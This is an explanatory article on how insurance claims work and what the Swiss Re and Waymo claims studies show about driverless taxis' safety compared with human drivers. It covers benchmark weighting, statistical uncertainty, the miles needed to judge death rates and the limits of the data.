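# Insurance claims as evidence of how safe deployed AI is compared with people

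## What is an insurance claim, and why might it say something about safety?

An insurance claim is a demand that an insurer pay for a loss under a policy. Insurers keep detailed records of claims to help them set prices, and these records also show how often a given group of drivers or model of car does damage. Driverless taxis are insured too, so researchers can compare claims against them with claims against human drivers. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, made this comparison over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. They reported 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. How well these figures measure safety depends on what counts as a claim and what has to happen before an insurer records one.

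### From impact to closed claim

If a driver runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, the claim begins when someone tells the insurer, by phone, online or through a lawyer's letter. An adjuster, who may be an employee or an outside contractor, then takes it over. According to Friedland (2010), in *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, the adjuster reviews whether the policy was in force that day, what it excludes, what its limits are, how bad the damage or injury is, how far the insured driver was at fault, and whether anyone else was. If the insurer owes or may owe money, the adjuster sets a case reserve, which is an estimate of what the insurer still has to pay on that claim. The claim closes when the insurer has paid, or when the adjuster concludes that the insurer owes nothing.

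A dented bumper can go through all of this in a day. An injury can take years. Friedland follows an invented injury claim against a car insurer, whose main events run like this:

| Date | Event | Paid so far plus reserve |
|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2008 | The accident happens; the insurer does not know of it | $0 |
| February 20, 2009 | Notice arrives and the adjuster sets a reserve | $15,000 |
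| May 1, 2009 | The insurer, doubting the claim, pays an outside adjuster | $15,500 |
| September 1, 2009 | The adjuster raises the reserve | $32,000 |
| March 1, 2010 | The insurer pays $24,000 for lost wages and medical bills and closes the claim | $26,000 |
| January 25, 2011 | The insurer reopens the claim and expects a legal defense | $46,000 |
| March 1, 2012 | The insurer pays the last legal costs and closes the claim again | $49,000 |

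The early estimates were reasonable given what the adjuster knew at the time. Reserves also depend on each insurer's own practice. Friedland notes that if a malpractice claim has an 80% chance of costing nothing and a 20% chance of costing $1 million, one insurer may reserve nothing, another $200,000 and another the full million. The number of claims is much steadier than their value. The claim in the table counts as one claim from February 2009 onward, while its value more than triples. This is a good reason to compare drivers by the number of claims before comparing the total value.

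### Which cover pays

The collision at the red light can produce several claims at once. *Auto insurance*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, separates third-party cover, for harm to other people, from first-party cover, for the policyholder's own losses. The rear driver's insurer pays for damage to the car in front under property damage liability, and for its driver's sore neck under bodily injury liability. It pays for the rear driver's own hood under collision cover, and for that driver's bruises under medical payments cover, which applies regardless of who was to blame. Comprehensive cover is for theft, hail, fire and collisions with deer.

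A third-party liability claim is a demand for compensation from the insurer of the party alleged to be responsible. Comparisons of machines with people mostly use property-damage claims, which cover damage to someone else's vehicle or property, and bodily-injury claims, which cover another person's injury or death.

Injury claims also depend on state law. In 33 states, by IIHS's count, the at-fault driver's insurer pays for injuries to others. In the other 17, insurers sell no-fault cover, under which the injured person's own insurer pays regardless of who caused the crash. The same neck injury can lead to a bodily-injury claim in California and a claim on the victim's own policy in Florida, so differences in injury claims between states partly reflect differences in insurance law.

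### Turning claims into rates

A count of claims means little without knowing how much driving produced it. Exposure is the amount of activity during which a loss could occur, and claim frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure. A 2001 textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, gives the formula as F = kC/E, where F is claim frequency, C is the number of claims, E is exposure and k is a scale factor, such as a million, that keeps the result readable.

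In an invented town, 4,000 cars each cover 10,000 miles a year, or 40 million miles in all. Other people bring 120 property-damage claims against the drivers that year, or 3 per million miles. A driverless taxi company in the same town runs 50 cars for 60,000 miles each, or 3 million miles in all, and faces 6 claims, or 2 per million miles. The taxis' rate per mile is a third lower. Car insurers, however, commonly measure exposure in insured vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one car insured for one year. On that measure the town has 3 claims per 100 cars and the taxi company has 12. The same claims now make the taxis look four times worse, because each taxi covers six times as many miles as a town car. Mileage has a milder effect on the figures for ordinary cars. IIHS observes that luxury and sports cars have low claim frequencies because their owners often have more cars than drivers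 and leave some of them parked.

Claim severity is the cost of a claim in money, which insurers usually quote as an average. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, give the example of 7,500 claims with $18.75 million of reported losses after 18 months, a severity of $2,500. They also point out that the analyst has to decide whether to count claims that closed without payment. That choice determines whether claim frequency measures how often people make claims or how often insurers accept that they owe money.

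The "after 18 months" also matters because claim counts and costs keep changing after the event. This change is called claim development, and Pollard and Zehnwirth trace it to delays in reporting and settling claims. If an analyst compares a driverless taxi fleet's claims from last month with claims against human drivers from five years ago, the fleet will look safer than it is, because some of the people it hurt have not yet filed claims.

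### Why safety researchers want claims

Every US state except New Hampshire requires drivers to carry liability insurance, as does the District of Columbia, according to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025). Even so, the Insurance Research Council (2025) estimates that 15.4% of drivers were uninsured in 2023, up from 12.4% in 2017, and that another 18.0% were underinsured. Human claim rates therefore describe people who bought insurance, who may well drive more carefully than people who did not. Underinsurance distorts a comparison of claim frequencies less, because it limits what the insurer pays but the claim is still counted.

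Claims also include many small crashes that police never record. The *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, gathered details of 2,299 crashes and estimated that about 30% of crashes go unreported to police. Most of the unreported crashes damaged only property. A similar survey in 1981 put the share at 47%. The owner of a dented car has more reason to call the other driver's insurer than to call the police. Some owners call neither, though, and a real weakness of the method is that it misses harms that never become claims.

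Insurance claims are among the few crash records that contain an opinion on fault from a party that has to pay if it accepts fault. The insurer therefore has a motive to contest weak claims, and the claimant has a motive to press them. This makes a paid claim evidence of bad driving, but not proof, since insurers also settle doubtful cases to save legal costs.

Insurers have compared cars in this way for decades. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS, holds records from companies with more than 85% of the US market for private passenger vehicles, and it ranks makes and models every year. PropertyCasualty360's *Automobiles ranked by losses* (2006) reported one such ranking, in which the Suzuki Aerio, a small car, had the most injury claims per insured vehicle year. NHTSA publishes HLDI's collision figures in a booklet that compares models. HLDI also compares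 claims for cars with and without a given safety feature, and claims before and after a change in the law.

These rankings have never cleanly separated the car from the person who buys it. According to IIHS, family station wagons and minivans have few crash claims, while large two-door cars, a class made up of versions of the Dodge Challenger, have many. IIHS suspects that the Challenger appeals to aggressive drivers. A driverless fleet is simpler in this respect, because the same software drives every car. In the first Swiss Re and Waymo study, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared kinds of drivers instead of kinds of cars. They used more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving to calculate a human benchmark, the claim rate they compared with the software's.

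### Police reports and federal crash reports

Police reports are the older and larger public source. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* counts 6,138,359 police-reported crashes in the United States that year, of which 37,654 were fatal, 1,697,252 caused injury and 4,403,453 damaged only property. A crash enters this record when someone calls the police and an officer files a report. The National Academies list the usual reasons a crash goes unreported: the parties settle privately, only one vehicle is involved, the damage falls below the legal minimum for reporting, or no injury is obvious at the scene. Police hear about fatal and serious-injury crashes far more reliably than about minor ones, so researchers who use police data as a benchmark for human drivers have to adjust it. Kusano and colleagues corrected for underreporting, vehicle type and road type when they compared Waymo's crashes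 with police-reported ones, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Companies file the other main record themselves, and what they must file depends on how much of the driving the machine does. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's taxis, is software and sensors that do all the driving within set conditions, with no person needed at the wheel. Partial automation is driver assistance that steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it at all times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) places partial automation at Level 2 of the industry's scale. Its legal definition of an ADS is slightly broader than the one above because it starts at Level 3, where a person must still be ready to take over on request. The distinction also matters for claims, because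 a claim against a partially automated car reflects both the software and the human driver who is supposed to be in charge.

Under this Standing General Order (SGO), companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. They must report within five days if anyone died or went to a hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag went off. For an ADS, a towed vehicle also triggers the five-day report. Companies must report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000, or if the damage is lower but the ADS car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The time limit for reporting starts even if the crash has only been alleged.

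NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems (ADS) and 3,704 for Level 2 (partial automation) systems, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). These counts don't show that partial automation is safer, because the reporting thresholds differ and the Standing General Order (SGO) collects no mileage, so neither count is a rate. The program exists to give early warning of defects, and NHTSA writes in the same notice that it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

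Suppose a driverless taxi backs into a parked car and does $600 of damage. The company must report the crash under the SGO, the police will probably never hear of it, and there will be a claim only if the car's owner seeks payment. Suppose instead that a human driver bumps the taxi while it is stopped, again causing $600 of damage and injuring nobody. That crash does not appear in the SGO data, and any property-damage claim would normally go to the human driver's insurer.

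### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of automated and human driving has to count the same kinds of events for both. If a researcher compares every SGO report with police-reported human crashes, the automated system looks less safe than it is, because the police data leave out human drivers' minor crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares SGO reports with NHTSA's sample of police-reported crashes. The reliability of such a comparison depends on how well the two datasets are adjusted to a common threshold.

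Exposure also has to be comparable, so both sides need to be measured in miles of a similar kind. Human mileage is harder to measure. A taxi company logs every mile its cars drive, but the first Swiss Re and Waymo study relied on estimates of how far insured people drive in a year, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cautions may be inaccurate.

Finally, the comparison needs enough claims. The invented taxi company had 6 claims in 3 million miles, compared with the 9 expected at the rate of the town's human drivers. If claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, a fleet with the same underlying claim rate as the town's drivers would still have 6 or fewer in about one year out of five, by luck alone.

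## How did Swiss Re and Waymo compare claims, and what did they find?

Swiss Re and Waymo published their first comparison in September 2023. It covered 3.8 million rider-only miles, Waymo's term for miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle, which is barely more than the invented taxi company drove. They published another in December 2024, covering 25.3 million miles. Both times they counted the third-party liability claims against Waymo, then estimated how many claims human drivers would have produced over the same distance in the same places.

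### The 2023 study

Swiss Re and Waymo had been working together since 2022 on ways to judge the risk of automated vehicles, according to Waymo (2023). Waymo drove the 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. For the human benchmark, Di Lillo and colleagues used Swiss Re's claims for private passenger cars, so they compared Waymo with ordinary motorists rather than taxi drivers. They grouped these claims by the policyholder's zip code and gave the most weight to the zip codes where Waymo drove the most.

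Swiss Re and Waymo's 2023 study counted only claims that had ended in a payment or probably would, according to *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). The study used payment as a proxy for responsibility, so it measures the harm that Waymo's cars cause to other people, not how often the cars are in crashes.

On this count, Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers. It had no bodily-injury claims, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. Over the 3.8 million miles Waymo drove, human drivers would have had about 12 property-damage claims and four injury claims, while Waymo had three and none. A fleet with the same injury-claim rate as human drivers would have no injury claims over this distance about 1.5% of the time, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.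 Waymo announced that its cars had "completely eliminated" bodily-injury claims. That was true of those miles, but the 2024 study includes two such claims, so the phrase was too strong as a description of the technology.

Di Lillo and colleagues also looked at more than 35 million miles of test driving, in which the software drove while a trained specialist at the wheel monitored it. Claims of both kinds were again significantly less frequent than for human drivers. Luck affects this result much less, since it covers roughly nine times the driverless mileage, but the result is also much harder to interpret. The specialist could step in, so the claims data can't show whether the software or the specialist prevented a claim. Kusano and colleagues left such miles out of their own crash study for this reason. The test miles are decent evidence that a supervised Waymo car does little damage, but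 they can't make up for the small number of driverless miles.

The 2023 study later went through peer review and appeared in the journal *Heliyon* in 2024.

### How the 2024 study calculated the human rate

The 2024 study used the same basic method and added Los Angeles and Austin. For Waymo, the researchers examined claims from collisions up to July 2024 as they stood on November 30 that year, so even the latest collisions had about four months to result in claims. As before, they counted a claim if Waymo's side had paid it or was likely to.

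To calculate a human benchmark, Swiss Re started with claims from 2017 to 2022 on cars registered in the zip codes where Waymo operates. The researchers converted the insured vehicle years into miles, using an estimate of annual mileage, and calculated a human claim rate for each of the four cities. They then averaged the four rates, weighting each city by its share of Waymo's miles.

The last step makes a large difference, as an invented example shows. A robotaxi company drives 3 million miles in a dense city and 1 million in a sprawling one. Insurers hold the following records for human drivers in the two cities:

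| | Dense city | Sprawling city |
|---|---|---|
| Insured vehicle years | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Estimated miles per car per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Human miles | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Property-damage claims | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Human claims per million miles | 6 | 3 |
| Robotaxi miles | 3 million | 1 million |
| Claims expected from human drivers over the robotaxi's miles | 18 | 3 |

Human drivers would have had 21 claims over the robotaxi company's 4 million miles, or 5.25 per million. If the company has three claims, that is 86% fewer. If the analyst pools both cities without weighting, the human rate becomes 18,000 claims over 5 billion miles, or 3.6 per million, and the company has 79% fewer claims. The weighted figure is better because the company did most of its driving in the city where claims are more common.

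A moderate error in the annual mileage estimate would also shift the result in the example by a few points. If people in both cities actually drive 12,000 miles a year, the human rates fall to 5 and 2.5, the expected claims fall from 21 to 17.5, and the reduction is 83%.

The real cities differ at least as much as the invented ones. Kusano and colleagues estimated that in 2022 people drove about 30 billion miles on surface streets in Los Angeles County and 25 billion in the Phoenix area, but less than 1 billion in San Francisco. San Francisco's drivers had 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 3.39 in Los Angeles. More than a quarter of Waymo's miles in the 2024 study were in San Francisco. Pooling all the human driving would have given the city almost no weight, making the benchmark crash rate too low for a fair comparison with Waymo.

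### Results at 25.3 million miles

Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, according to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024). The table compares these results with those from 2023. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for Waymo's rate, assuming claims arrive independently.

| Comparison | Waymo claims | Waymo claims per million miles | Human claims per million miles | Claims expected from human drivers | Reduction |
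|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, property damage | 3 | 0.78 (0.16 to 2.31) | 3.26 | about 12 | 76% |
| 2023 study, bodily injury | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.97) | 1.11 | about 4 | 100% |
| 2024 study, property damage | 9 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.68) | 3.08 | 78 | 88% |
| 2024 study, bodily injury | 2 | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.29) | 1.04 | 26 | 92% |

Even the top of each range is below the human rate. In the 2023 study, the top of the injury range is only slightly below it, at 0.97 against 1.11. In the 2024 study, the tops of both ranges are well below the human rates.

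The human benchmark fell by only about 6% between the studies for both kinds of claim, although Swiss Re used a different pool of records for the second, with more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, and added two cities. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the benchmark doesn't vary greatly with the choice of years and places, though one company calculated it both times in much the same way.

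The 2024 study's 25.3 million miles appear to be Waymo's running total, which would include the 3.8 million miles from 2023, so the study is not an independent repeat. Removing those miles makes little difference, leaving about six property-damage claims over 21.5 million miles, where human drivers would have had around 66.

Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. If both closed without payment, the reduction would be 100% again, and if one more injury claim arrived late, it would drop from 92% to 88%. The reduction would be large in either case, but with so few claims, the second digit of "92%" is not very reliable.

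Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and one of the researchers, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay out for many reasons other than responsibility, but are a very good one. Waymo went further in its announcement, calling the study robust evidence that it was not responsible for the vast majority of collisions involving its cars.

Waymo has far more collisions than claims, but a count of claims isn't enough to establish who was responsible for those collisions. Up to October 2023, Waymo reported about ten crashes per million miles under the SGO, and Kusano and colleagues note that in many of them the Waymo car was parked or had properly stopped. But in about half of the crashes they studied in traffic, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A crash without a paid claim may therefore be one that Waymo didn't cause, or one that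 nobody thought worth pursuing. This doesn't undermine the comparison with human drivers as long as people are about as likely to pursue a claim against Waymo as against another motorist.

### The comparison with newer cars

Waymo's cars are modern, while the average car on the road is several years old, and many cars lack the safety equipment that is common on new ones. A comparison with all cars could therefore reflect differences in equipment as well as in driving. To address this, the 2024 study uses a latest-generation benchmark, which is Swiss Re's human benchmark restricted to cars from model year 2018 on. According to Waymo, these newer cars typically offer automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning, lane keeping assistance and blind spot warning.

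At this benchmark's rates, human drivers would have had 63 property-damage claims and 21 bodily-injury claims over Waymo's 25.3 million miles, or about 2.5 and 0.8 per million miles. Waymo had nine property-damage claims, which is 86% fewer, and two bodily-injury claims, which is 90% fewer.

People in newer cars had about a fifth fewer claims of both kinds than drivers overall. The researchers picked these cars by model year, so the gap can't all be credited to the equipment. As with the Challenger, people who buy new cars may also drive differently. The cause hardly matters for judging Waymo, because the gap is small compared with the difference between human drivers and Waymo. Property-damage claims were 8.7 times as frequent for drivers overall as for Waymo, and 7 times as frequent for drivers of newer cars.

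A harder benchmark would be a sober, attentive driver in a new car. In the notes to its public crash data, Waymo says it has not calculated a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. It also knows of no public data that would allow a thorough comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Waymo defends using all local drivers as the benchmark by saying that this measures the effect of adding its cars to existing traffic. A regulator could reasonably want to know that effect, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend with a new car needs a different comparison, which the latest-generation benchmark provides only in part.

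### Two inconsistencies in the 2024 paper

The 2024 paper describes the change in Waymo's mix of cities since the earlier study as minimal, but its figures show San Francisco's share of the miles falling from 73.3% in the 2023 study to 28.2% in the 2024 study. Because the benchmark depends on these shares, an error in them could affect the main results.

The paper most likely swaps San Francisco and Phoenix when it describes the earlier study. If San Francisco had 73.3% of the 3.8 million miles, it would have had 2.8 million. But Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo had driven only 1.76 million rider-only miles there by the end of October 2023, almost two months after the first study came out, against 5.34 million in Phoenix. They also cite a separate count of just under 1 million San Francisco miles between September 2022 and August 2023. If Phoenix had the 73.3%, San Francisco had 26.7%,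 or about 1 million miles, which is close to that count. Its share then rose only from 26.7% to 28.2%, a change that can fairly be called "minimal".

The published benchmarks suggest that the mistake is in the text, not the calculation. In the police data that Kusano and colleagues use, human drivers have about three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If injury claims follow a similar pattern, cutting San Francisco's weight from 73% to 28% would have lowered the human injury benchmark by roughly a third, but it fell only from 1.11 to 1.04.

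The other, smaller inconsistency is that the paper defines the latest-generation benchmark as model years 2018 to 2021 in one place and 2018 to 2022 in another. Waymo's announcement and website both give 2018 to 2021, so that is probably correct. The difference would matter little, because Swiss Re's human claims end in 2022 and cars from the 2022 model year could have added only a year or so of driving.

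Neither slip undermines the results, but a reviewer or copy editor should catch both. Waymo's website, which includes crash data through June 2026, still lists the 2024 paper as under peer review.

### Who supplied the data, and who can check it

The 2024 paper has six authors, four of whom list Waymo as their employer. The 2023 paper also has six, and at least three of them worked for Waymo, since Gode, Ruoshu Chen and Trent Victor also appear on the crash study by Kusano and colleagues, whose authors were all Waymo employees. Waymo introduced the 2023 study as research led by Swiss Re. Its lead author, Luigi Di Lillo, did work at Swiss Re, but it would have been better to call the research joint.

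Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and Swiss Re supplied the human benchmark. Neither paid the other for the work, but both have a commercial interest in the result. Waymo needs permission from regulators and trust from passengers, and Swiss Re hopes to sell insurance for automated vehicles. In Waymo's 2023 announcement, Di Lillo said insurers could provide support that would "spur widespread adoption" of the technology. But a reinsurer that misjudges a risk will eventually lose money, so Swiss Re has a reason to get the numbers right for its own use, although this doesn't oblige it to publish everything it knows.

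The claim counts, mileage and human rates are public, so anyone can recalculate the reductions and the ranges around them. They can also look up Waymo's SGO reports to see which collisions involved an alleged injury.

Swiss Re's claims data for human drivers are private, so outsiders cannot recalculate the human rate, try a different estimate of annual mileage, or test the effect of leaving a particular zip code out of the benchmark. They also cannot see the claims against Waymo that the researchers judged unlikely to lead to payment. The count included only two injury claims, so one such judgment could have changed it by half.

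The 2024 study's published totals imply a lower human claim rate than its benchmark. Dividing 500,000 claims by 200 billion miles gives 2.5 claims per million miles, while the benchmark, adding both kinds of claim together, is 4.1. (For the 2023 study, the same sums give 4.8 and 4.4, which are much closer.) The claim and mileage totals are rounded, and some difference is expected because San Francisco counts for far more in the benchmark than in the pool of human driving. But for this to explain the whole gap, San Francisco's claim rate would have to be more than three times that of the other cities. That is possible, but there may be a simpler explanation, such as a pool that covers a wider area than the four cities. Even if 2.5 were the right benchmark, Waymo's 11 claims would compare with about 63, a reduction of 83%. The gap is therefore no reason to reject the finding, but only Swiss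 Re can explain it, and publishing the claim rate for each city would help.

Readers can check much more of the calculation in Waymo's crash comparison than in the claims studies. Waymo's website offers downloads of the miles driven in each city, a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, the human benchmark, and a map-based breakdown of where both Waymo and human drivers drove. A researcher who distrusts Waymo's method can use these data to rerun the comparison with another method. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, praises this openness on Waymo's website and hopes that other companies will follow.

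### Other operators and later miles

Any company that runs driverless cars could commission a similar study. To judge Zoox, Tesla, Baidu's Apollo Go or Pony.ai in the same way, a researcher would need the company's driverless miles in each city, its paid claims and an insurer's records for human drivers in the same areas. Getting the mileage is often the first obstacle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that comparisons with human crash and claim rates are limited to operators that publish their mileage. Kusano and colleagues studied only Waymo because they had no mileage data from other companies.

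Some researchers work around the missing data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites the 2024 claims study, but bases its own calculation on public crash reports and estimates exposure from the mileage milestones that Waymo announces. This allows a rough estimate of liability without access to an insurer's files, but it requires guessing which crashes would have led to a payment.

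Cruise, a former driverless taxi operator in San Francisco, used crashes instead of claims. It compared its first million driverless miles with more than 5.6 million miles of human ride-hailing in the city and reported 65% fewer crashes. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, the human figure came from two university studies of leased ride-hailing cars, which together produced an estimate of one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. That is about 21 times the rate of property-damage claims in Swiss Re's 2024 benchmark, mainly because the ride-hailing studies counted very light contacts, including some that did no damage. Cruise's 65% and Waymo's 88% describe different events, so they can't be used to rank the two companies.

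The claims evidence on Waymo is getting old. Its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, and the latest claims study mentioned on its website covers 25.3 million of them, or about 9%. That study includes nothing from Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by the same date, and nothing from software released after July 2024. Newer software may well be better, but it may also have new faults, and a larger fleet meets more unusual situations.

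Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles and its insurers have the claims, so a new study could be far more precise than the last one. If Waymo's claim rates had stayed the same, those miles would have produced about 97 property-damage claims and 21 bodily-injury claims, compared with roughly 836 and 282 for human drivers at the 2024 benchmark.

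## How much can a handful of claims prove?

So far, the claims evidence on Waymo rests on nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. Luck has a large effect on counts this small. It is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between Waymo and human drivers, but the true reductions could be noticeably smaller than the reported 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury. Eleven claims are also very little evidence about deaths, or about software Waymo has not yet released.

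### The ranges around nine and two

Statisticians usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that claims arrive independently and at a steady rate per mile. If a fleet's claim rate multiplied by its mileage gives an average of μ claims, the chance of exactly k claims is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

A fleet that averages nine claims per 25.3 million miles will have exactly nine over that distance only 13% of the time, and between 4 and 15 about 96% of the time.

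An analyst knows the count and has to estimate the average from it. The exact interval, also called the Garwood interval, covers the averages that fit the count reasonably well. For nine property-damage claims, it runs from 4.12 to 17.08. If the average were 4.12, a fleet would have nine or more claims only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 17.08, the fleet would have nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. (For a count of n, the lower end is half the 2.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and the upper end is half the 97.5th percentile with 2n + 2.) Dividing by 25.3 million miles gives 0.163 to 0.675 property-damage claims per million miles. For two injury claims, the interval is 0.24 to 7.22, or 0.010 to 0.286 per million miles.

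Waymo's claim rate is between about 78% and 95% lower than the human rate of 3.08 for property damage, and between 73% and 99% lower than the human rate of 1.04 for injuries.

These ranges treat the human rates as fixed, which is reasonable as far as chance is concerned because Swiss Re's pool is so large. Waymo shows this on its website by holding its own record constant, at 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, and varying the amount of human driving in the comparison. Beyond 100 million human miles, adding more barely changed the range. A large pool doesn't protect against bias, though, such as an error in Swiss Re's mileage estimate.

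### What a few more injury claims would do

The count of two injury claims was provisional because both were still open. The table shows how the injury result would change if the count were different and the human rate stayed the same.

| Injury claims against Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both close unpaid) | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| 2 (as reported) | 92% | 73% to 99% |
| 4 (two more arrive) | 85% | 61% to 96% |
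| 17 | 35% | 3% increase to 62% reduction |

The study counted two injury claims for Waymo, so two late claims would double its rate, which would still be far below the human rate. The uncertainty range around Waymo's rate would not include the human rate until Waymo had 17 injury claims. No plausible number of late claims would therefore overturn the finding that Waymo has fewer injury claims than human drivers, but late claims could change the size of the reduction.

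The 2023 study's finding of no injury claims was much more fragile because it covered only 3.8 million miles. A fleet with a true rate of 0.95 claims per million miles, only 14% below the human rate, would average 3.6 claims over that distance and have none 2.7% of the time. That probability is just above the 2.5% cutoff, so the study could not rule out a rate that high.

If Waymo's claim rates have held steady since the 2024 study, a new study of all its 271.3 million miles would narrow the ranges to about 86% to 91% for property damage and 89% to 95% for injuries.

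### Miles needed to judge deaths

These miles provide very little evidence about death rates because deaths are so rare. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would average 0.28 deaths over 25.3 million miles. Average drivers would usually have no deaths over that distance, so a fleet with none has only matched the usual human result.

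If a fleet has r deaths per mile, its chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To show that it is less deadly than people, it has to drive so far that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death. Setting e^(−rm) to 0.05 gives m = 3.0/r, which is 272 million miles at the 2025 rate. (The ranges above leave 2.5% at each end. By that stricter standard, the fleet would need 335 million.) Any death raises the requirement:

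| Deaths so far | Miles to show a death rate below the human one | Miles to show less than half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 545 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 863 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 1.14 billion |

The top row assumes no deaths, which is optimistic even for a good fleet. A fleet whose true death rate was half that of human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 272 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of none. A fleet would need to drive 3.4 billion miles without a death to show that it had cut deaths by 92%, as much as injury claims fell.

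*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that showing a death rate half the human one would take 844 million miles. It uses an older, higher human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 422 million miles, then doubles that as a safety margin. The newest official rate is even lower, at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Using it would raise the 272 million miles to 294 million, but death rates tend to be higher in the second half of the year, so the full-year 2025 rate is safer to use.

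Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the table's first entry, but it says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in its areas. It also doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. The national death rate is only a rough guide to the rate in Waymo's cities. NHTSA's 2025 estimates are 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles in Arizona and 1.11 in California, so a fleet would need about 200 million death-free miles to show a lower death rate than Arizona's drivers, and about 270 million for California's.

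The analyst also has to decide which deaths count. In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). A study of paid liability claims would probably leave this death out, while a count of fatal crashes involving Waymo would include it. Either choice is defensible if the human benchmark follows the same rule.

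### Why small claims can't stand in for deaths

A fleet with 92% fewer injury claims doesn't necessarily have about 92% fewer deaths, because the software reduces some kinds of crash more than others. By Waymo's count, its cars were in 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 241, a reduction of 95%. For front-to-rear crashes the figures were 34 and 57, a reduction of 41%. The effect on deaths depends on which kinds of crash kill people, and claims for minor damage are a poor guide to that.

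Serious crashes can also have causes that are rare in minor ones. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a crash in which a wheel came off, which careful lane-keeping would not have prevented.

Suppose a fleet drives very well except for a rare fault that kills someone every 50 million miles on average. It would be nearly twice as deadly as human drivers. Yet it would have a 60% chance of causing no deaths over 25.3 million miles, and its claims record could look just like Waymo's.

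Researchers can study deaths in other ways before a fleet has driven billions of miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in them. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now. The simulations can't reveal deaths from mistakes that only software would make, because they cover only crashes that humans had.

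*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes combining road miles with what engineers already know about a design. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a statement such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level" and assumes the least favorable starting beliefs that fit it. If the starting confidence is high and well founded, the fleet needs far fewer miles to demonstrate its safety. The hard part is then justifying that confidence, which claims data can't do.

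### When the software changes

A robotaxi company can replace its driving software overnight, much faster than human drivers change their habits. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that models with a constant event rate suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Waymo's fleet and the conditions it drives in both change.

If the claim rate changes between software releases but claims remain independent, the total still follows a Poisson distribution, and the range is still valid for the average rate over the whole period. But the range is too narrow as a forecast. Nine claims could be eight under old software and one under new software, or the reverse, and these two cases would lead to very different predictions.

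The published figures show a faint sign of improvement. If the 2024 study includes the miles from 2023, Waymo had three property-damage claims in its first 3.8 million miles and six in the next 21.5 million, so its rate fell from 0.79 to 0.28 claims per million miles. But even if the rate had been constant, there would be about a one in seven chance of at least three of the nine claims falling in those early miles, so the drop could easily be luck.

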